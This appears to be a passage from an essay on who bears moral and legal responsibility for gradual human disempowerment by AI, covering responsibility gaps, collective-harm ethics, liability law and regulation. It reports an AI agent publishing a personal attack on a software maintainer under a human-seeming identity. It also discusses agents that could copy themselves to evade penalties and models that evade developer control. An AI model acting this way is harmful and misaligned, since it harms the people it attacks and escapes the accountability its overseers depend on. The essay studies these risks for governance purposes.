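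Naumov and Tao prove that, when agents know all the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every possible sequence of moves includes a point at which one agent can guarantee either result, though the agent may differ from one sequence to another. A university dean who can either settle a question or pass it to a committee is such a dictator, and is responsible for whatever the committee decides. When agents have incomplete information, the class of procedures without gaps falls strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship.

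The ten firms in version two have no dictator. If all of them adopt, no firm could have guaranteed that fewer than six would, so there is a gap. Having agents decide in turn sometimes closes a gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that needs a man and a woman in matching colours. If the woman dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. Taking turns doesn't close the gap for the firms, because if the sixth firm holds back after five adoptions, any of the remaining four can take its place. A government that could forbid the sixth adoption would close the gap, because it, like the dean, would be responsible for the loss if it left the decision to the market.

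But the definition excuses too much. The members of the dean's committee are never responsible under it, even if all three vote for something terrible. The theorem is better read as a result about individual control than as proof that nobody is to blame. With a weaker definition, Braham and van Hees find that a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids, but only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. This seems closer to the case of AI, where a developer might be responsible for releasing an unsafe product and a ministry for leaving no official able to overrule it.

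### The case that every contributor is responsible

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit first tried to condemn small contributions by proposing that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In one of his examples, each of a thousand torturers turns a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, but by the last notch he is in agony.

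Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in that set. A torturer can say that his turn of the dial made no difference, and so was not among the acts that did the harm. The tree trunk test would settle which firms belong to the set in version two, but Nefsky also asks why belonging to it gives anyone a reason to act differently when that would change nothing. Parfit had by then withdrawn the principle in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he says that the mistake was his and that it is enough to ask what each person ought to do given what they have reason to believe.

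Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the expected harm of each contribution is enough to condemn each contributor. Suppose that a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases have no effect, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is the suffering of one chicken, just as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale.

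The same reasoning applies to version two. Suppose a firm doesn't know how many of the other nine will adopt, and treats every number from none to nine as equally likely. The chance that exactly five will is one in ten, and in that case the total harm to the others from the firm's own adoption is 90. The expected harm to them is therefore 9, exactly as in version one, against a gain of 3 for the firm. So a firm that doesn't know how close the threshold is can't use the threshold as an excuse.

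Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this kind of answer. Part of the difficulty, discussed in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that people may know more than the average effect of an act. For instance, if a supply chain has a lot of slack, a shopper can be fairly sure that one purchase won't trigger anything. Competition can put the firms in a similar position. If each of the other nine is 90% likely to adopt, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly five do is only about 0.7%, so the expected harm to the others falls to about 0.7, well below the gain of 3. Kagan's argument therefore counts much more heavily against firms that adopt while the outcome is still open than against those that adopt when nearly everyone else is certain to.

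There may also be no threshold. It is hard to believe that people still control their government after one ministry automates but lose control when the next one does. Nefsky has criticised Kagan for assuming that some single act must make the difference in cases like that of the torturers. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that she exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's reasoning but argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, by contrast, allows that there may be no fact about whether one small contribution plays any causal role. This dispute doesn't affect version one, in which each adoption does measurable harm. So how much responsibility individual adopters have depends partly on whether real AI adoption is more like version one or version two.

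### Firms, states and crowds

Even if each contributor is to blame, their combined blame may seem too small for the harm. Da Silva (2024) discusses such cases, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in *Responsibility Gaps*. Holding the organisation responsible as well as the individuals could make up the difference.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends this idea with a case that Braham and van Hees examine in detail. A committee of three workers must decide whether everyone should give up some pay for a safety device. Under its rules, the purchase goes ahead if a majority agrees on each of three points: the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different point, so all three oppose the purchase. But each point passes by two votes to one, so the purchase goes ahead. Pettit says that people harmed by the decision can blame only the group,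 since every member was against it. If nobody held groups responsible, people could also arrange to do harm through a group and escape blame.

Braham and van Hees reply that the members might be responsible after all. Any of them could have voted no on all three points, and whether they should have depends on whether it is reasonable to expect people to vote against their honest beliefs. A more basic objection, from Parfit's draft, is that blame attaches only to individuals. Pettit's view still explains how a firm can be an agent at all, which the ten-firm example took for granted. A firm has procedures for weighing reasons and changing course, and so does a state. The market in which the ten firms compete has no such procedures, so on Pettit's view the ten firms can be responsible, but the market can't share the blame with them.

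Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even an unorganised crowd can be responsible. If several strangers on a train watch one passenger slowly strangle another, and could easily stop him by acting together, they can't excuse themselves by saying that they were not a group. When it is less clear what to do, Held thinks they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide. Nefsky similarly says that people who cause collective harm usually have no joint project, but typically have the opportunity to start one to prevent it.

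This fits ten firms that know one another, because they could meet, agree to stop at five adopters and compensate the other five. It fits the millions of people who use AI at work much less well, because they can't meet and don't agree on what the danger is. The train passengers can also see the strangling, whereas informed people still disagree about whether gradual disempowerment would happen.

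### A duty to change the arrangement

Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), argued that blame is poorly suited to harms of this kind. Her main example is clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly follow accepted rules, and together they keep unjust conditions in place. Young says that everyone who takes part has a forward-looking responsibility to join with others in changing the arrangement, whether or not they are to blame for it. People who have more power over it or benefit more from it have to do more. Victims share the duty, since they have the greatest interest in change and often understand the problem best.

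Applied to AI, Young's view would require the most from governments and the leading developers, a good deal from large firms that profit from replacing staff, and little from an office worker whose employer chose the software. This is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion about the climate, quoted in Freiman (2024), that our real obligations are "to get governments to do their job". Both views face the same difficulty, because one person's letter or vote seems as unlikely to change policy as one drive is to change the climate. Young can answer that people should join organisations large enough to have an effect, but each of them could still say that the organisation would manage without them.

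In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to act and ignores it year after year, others must eventually be able to blame them for it. This seems right, and it improves Young's view. A developer might be blameless for the incentives it faces in 2026 and still deserve blame in 2036 if it has done nothing to change them by then.

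### Ignorance and competition as excuses

How far ignorance excuses an adopter depends on what it had reason to believe. In his draft, Parfit says that unreasonable beliefs can't justify a person's acts, so it is not enough that someone sincerely saw no danger. Philosophers still dispute when ignorance is an excuse and when it is a fault. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* traces this debate through work on negligence.

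Public warnings weaken the excuse more for some than for others. Critch and Russell report that in 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". An executive who signed it can't later claim never to have heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. But the statement doesn't mention a slow loss of control, and it gives no guidance to a firm choosing purchasing software. Later work on gradual disempowerment describes the process, though critics such as Davidson give serious reasons to doubt it. A large developer has the staff to study that dispute and should do so, but a small business could reasonably leave it to regulators.

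People can also plead ignorance more easily late in the process than early. The boards in the production web can't understand what their companies are doing, but people chose to hand over the decisions while they could still understand them. Braham and van Hees similarly argue that a committee member who votes against a bad decision may still be responsible if the vote could not have taken place without her agreeing to join.

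Competition excuses a firm only when holding back would be unreasonable. Braham and van Hees give the example of a driver who hands his car to an armed robber and is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows. A firm that would go bankrupt without AI, and whose customers would move to an automated rival, is in a somewhat similar position. The pressure only mitigates a firm's blame if the firm would merely earn less by holding back, as in version one, where it would give up 2 to spare others 9. The robber is also an outside threat, whereas the ten firms pressure one another, since each adoption makes it harder for the next firm to refuse.

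Competition is an even weaker excuse for a firm that opposes rules binding all its competitors. In version one, such a rule would leave every firm at 0 instead of -7. If a firm says it has to automate because its rivals do, that doesn't excuse lobbying against a rule that would stop them all.

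## Whom the law can hold to account for harm with many causes

A firm can deserve blame for its part in a collective harm without owing anyone compensation. To win compensation, a plaintiff generally has to identify a defendant and show that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused an injury a court can measure. Under strict liability, which applies to some dangerous activities, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but must still identify a defendant and show that the defendant's activity caused an injury.

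### Why an ordinary lawsuit would fail

Suppose a woman in 2045 has lost her trade to software and lives on state payments that nobody at the benefits office can change. No party she could vote for offers to change them either. She wants to sue someone for her loss of influence.

She would have trouble deciding whom to sue. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that responsibility for AI harms is spread across model developers, application builders, the organisations that deploy AI, and users. Her list would also include every employer that automated her trade.

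Few of these would have breached a duty to her. A company may usually replace staff with software if it follows employment law, and software that did what its buyer asked is probably not defective.

Causation is just as hard to prove. Courts commonly ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. A worker harmed by one firm's automation would have been harmed anyway, because other firms were automating too. Some courts accept a substantial contribution instead, but one employer's purchase is a tiny part of a worldwide change. Even when a single product caused the harm, Bengio and colleagues say, it can be hard to trace it to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

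The biggest obstacle to a lawsuit may be the nature of the injury. Lost influence has no market price, and US federal courts generally refuse to hear a complaint that the plaintiff shares equally with everyone else. A plaintiff who suffers only relative disempowerment might even be richer than before. Absolute disempowerment would cause injuries that any court could recognise, such as hunger, but by then she might be unable to use the courts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could come to draft and interpret laws that people can't understand without its help.

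Kasirzadeh's accumulative account fits existing law better, because many of the smaller harms it describes, such as fraud and break-ins, are already crimes or grounds for a lawsuit. If victims could reliably recover their losses, fewer of these harms would build up. But even a simple claim can be difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, and it would have raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies also have less reason to pay for safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

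### Conditions that leave nobody accountable

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue in *No One to Blame* (2026) that better standards and audits can't remove all of these obstacles. They define accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a body, such as a court or regulator, that can judge them and impose consequences. If nobody in an arrangement can fill that role, no effort within it will produce accountability.

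Their study had three stages. They searched a database of academic papers for work on AI and unaccountability, which returned 472 results, and after screening these and following up citations they analysed 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and social research backgrounds, which they had collected for a broader project. Finally, they turned the resulting 20 themes into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The themes fall into nine categories:

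| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, companies and chains of AI agents, or powerful companies escape the rules |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor at the centre of the claim |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building AI don't know about them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain what the AI did or trace it to a source |
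| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand punishment or learn from it |
| Temporal rationalization | AI works too fast for people to oversee, or oversight decays as systems and staff change |
| Accountability displacement | People pass the blame on, defer to the AI, or hold formal responsibility without real authority |
| Ideological rationalization | Companies describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
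| Economic-driven prioritization | Organisations put speed and profit ahead of accountability |

These conditions can reinforce one another. Competition encourages companies to keep their systems secret, for instance, and secrecy makes the systems harder to oversee.

The OpenClaw case began when an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. A maintainer rejected it, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him under a human-seeming identity. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

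That is good evidence that a defendant can be hard to find, but the case involved one agent and one victim. It also provides little evidence about competition, which drives gradual disempowerment, because pressure for profit was one of the three conditions they did not detect. They acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may partly explain the high count.

The framework is also less pessimistic than its title suggests. In the discussion, the only conditions that no reform could change are those that depend on capacities AI lacks, such as the ability to experience punishment or remorse. New rules or incentives could change most of the others, though whoever benefits from the present arrangement would resist. Where an AI can't be accountable, a legislature can still make a person or company pay regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use. The study therefore supports redesigning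 liability more than abandoning it.

### What current AI laws count as harm

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

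- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Accumulated harm from many lawful uses falls outside this definition. The statute doesn't define "single incident", so a lawyer might argue that a cascade of failures over several weeks was one incident. That argument would be much harder to make about separate purchases by thousands of firms over twenty years. Those purchases also wouldn't normally involve any of the listed conduct, and a loss of influence isn't physical injury or property damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which could include an agency handing its decisions to AI.

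The law would cover the cyberattack on the power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful oversight and did enough damage, but not the years of disinformation and job losses that left society unable to recover.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The law doesn't compensate victims, though they can still sue under other laws. From 2027 a state department will advise each year on which models and developers the law should cover, but the statute doesn't require it to review which harms the law covers. There is a good reason for a narrow definition of harm. A developer can test whether its model helps to make a weapon, but nobody has a comparable test for whether one model weakens citizens'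 control over their government.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same definition, which requires a single incident, so it doesn't cover accumulated harm either. Companies that only use AI models, or build products on other companies' models, have no duties as frontier developers, according to the law firm DWT's analysis *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This leaves out nearly all the adopters whose decisions matter in gradual disempowerment. But from 2028, the state's financial regulator will report each year on any changes it recommends to the law, and could propose a wider definition. Both state laws may face a federal challenge. A week before New York's governor signed the original act, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y.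 Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition doesn't require a single incident or a minimum number of deaths, so accumulated harm could qualify.

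The code of practice that helps companies comply has a narrower emphasis. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include some of the damage to culture that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Chin separates sudden loss of control, which leading developers typically test for, from gradual loss of control. The code also gives features that help to identify systemic risks. Two of them, cascading effects and irreversibility, fit a slow loss of influence well, but a third, high speed, does not. Each company also assesses its own models, while the harm may come from everyone's models together. So although the text of the EU rules partly covers accumulated harm, most of it probably falls outside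 them in practice.

Compensation in the EU depends on other laws. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but the EU never adopted it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it only covers harm caused by a defective product, and the woman in the example has no defective product to blame.

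### Developers or deployers

The case for holding developers liable is that they are few, are easy to find, and know more about their models than anyone else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes treating uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as abnormally dangerous unless its developer can show that it is safe. It argues that liability based on one party's fault isn't enough, because many parties help create a dangerous system and nobody fully understands how it works. It also proposes making executives personally liable, since a fine imposed after years in court may have little effect on a large company.

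This would be a strong deterrent against a sudden disaster. It suits gradual disempowerment less well, because a developer could meet the safety requirement honestly and still contribute to the outcome. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem of causation either.

Organisations that deploy AI have more direct control than its developers do over whether people keep any authority. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A benefits office can often stop a harm at once by letting an official overrule the software, which the model's developer can't do. Deployers may also be easier to sue. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the company's liability is relatively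 clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

A law could require deployers to keep officials with real power to overrule AI, and to record how often they use it. Someone harmed by an office that had no such official could identify a specific breach. But deployers often know little about the systems they buy. As Hopkins and colleagues explain, one AI's output may become another's training data, and the same output could have come from several sources, so it may be impossible to find where an error began. An official who can't check the software may simply approve whatever it recommends. And a deployer that keeps people in charge when its rivals don't is in the same position as a firm that holds back alone in the ten-firm example.

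### Suing the AI

Some AI agents may have no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a rule requiring every AI to have a responsible human owner doesn't help. Even a living owner might hide behind shell companies, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

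Leibo and colleagues compare AI to ships under maritime law. When a shipowner is abroad and out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. They likewise treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could be sued without having the right to vote. The state might require it to hold capital or insurance against the damage it could do, and a court could take its money or shut it down.

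Legal personhood could have helped in the matplotlib case, where the agent was the only party anyone could see. Its main weakness is that software is much easier to copy than a ship. An agent facing a penalty might copy itself and carry on under a new name, so the scheme depends on a reliable way to register and identify agents. Personhood could also make gradual disempowerment worse. The threat of a penalty might work because an agent with its own money has something to lose, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets to stop influence from moving to AI. Personhood also wouldn't give the woman a case, because no court could name a single agent whose conduct took away her influence.

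### Paying without fault

Shared liability schemes compensate victims without identifying which company caused each injury. Under market-share liability, each company pays in proportion to its share of sales. The California Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women who developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant. Many companies had sold DES, and the women couldn't prove which one had made the pills their mothers took.

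Market-share liability has some appeal for AI, since victims may also be unable to say whose model harmed them, but it fits AI less well than it fit DES. The DES companies had sold essentially the same drug, and the plaintiffs had a definite illness. AI products differ greatly in what they do, and sales are a poor guide to how much each one reduces human control. A chatbot that millions use for recipes may reduce it less than a single system that drafts a country's laws.

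A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding which company harmed them. Tran looks at existing schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, and sorts risks by complexity and by how long an effective response takes. Insurance works best when it is easy to identify the victims and measure their losses, and worst when the harm is complex, diffuse and slow, as in environmental decline. Gradual disempowerment belongs in this second group. A public fund could cover more than private insurers can, but taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should underwrite the risks of private AI companies.

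Taxes face the fewest legal obstacles because a government can collect them before anyone is injured. In the first version of the ten-firm example, a tax of more than 2 on each adoption would stop the firms from adopting. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI, to fund payments to people and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The subsidy is the more promising use of the money because it could preserve some of people's bargaining power. Payments alone would run into the problem of shifted burdens.

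### Governments and the limits of one country's rules

All of these schemes need a government to create and enforce them. The strongest argument for making governments answerable is that only they can bind every competitor within a country. They can also act before a court could identify any injury.

Kasirzadeh proposes that governments address decisive risk by controlling advanced AI centrally, much as they try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, a network of bodies would each monitor their own sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they watch for threats to the whole banking system. This seems the right structure for a problem that no single regulator can see in full, but monitoring alone doesn't establish who has to act on a warning.

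Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that these bodies could track. The economic measures include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. Others include how much popular content comes from AI, how complex legislation has become, and whether voting and other democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. Some of these figures are weak evidence of disempowerment by themselves, but they could give legislators something specific to regulate. For example, if the law limited unsupervised spending by AI, a regulator could act against a company for exceeding the limit without having to prove that any particular citizen was harmed.

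Kulveit and colleagues also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting how far AI can act alone in some fields. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces the benefits of AI, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least control. For this reason they think success depends on international coordination, and they also call for research into keeping whole societies, not just individual AI systems, aligned with people.

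Governments also can't be relied on to limit themselves, since they have their own reasons to adopt AI and citizens can seldom sue them for failing to pass a law. Elections are the usual remedy, but the gradual disempowerment that the limits are meant to prevent also weakens elections. An agreement between rival states would be even harder to achieve. Tran observes that financial crises have sometimes pushed states to cooperate because delay had immediate consequences, whereas slow and diffuse harms rarely create that urgency. National limits could still be worth having before an agreement exists, because they would keep people in positions where they could demand one.
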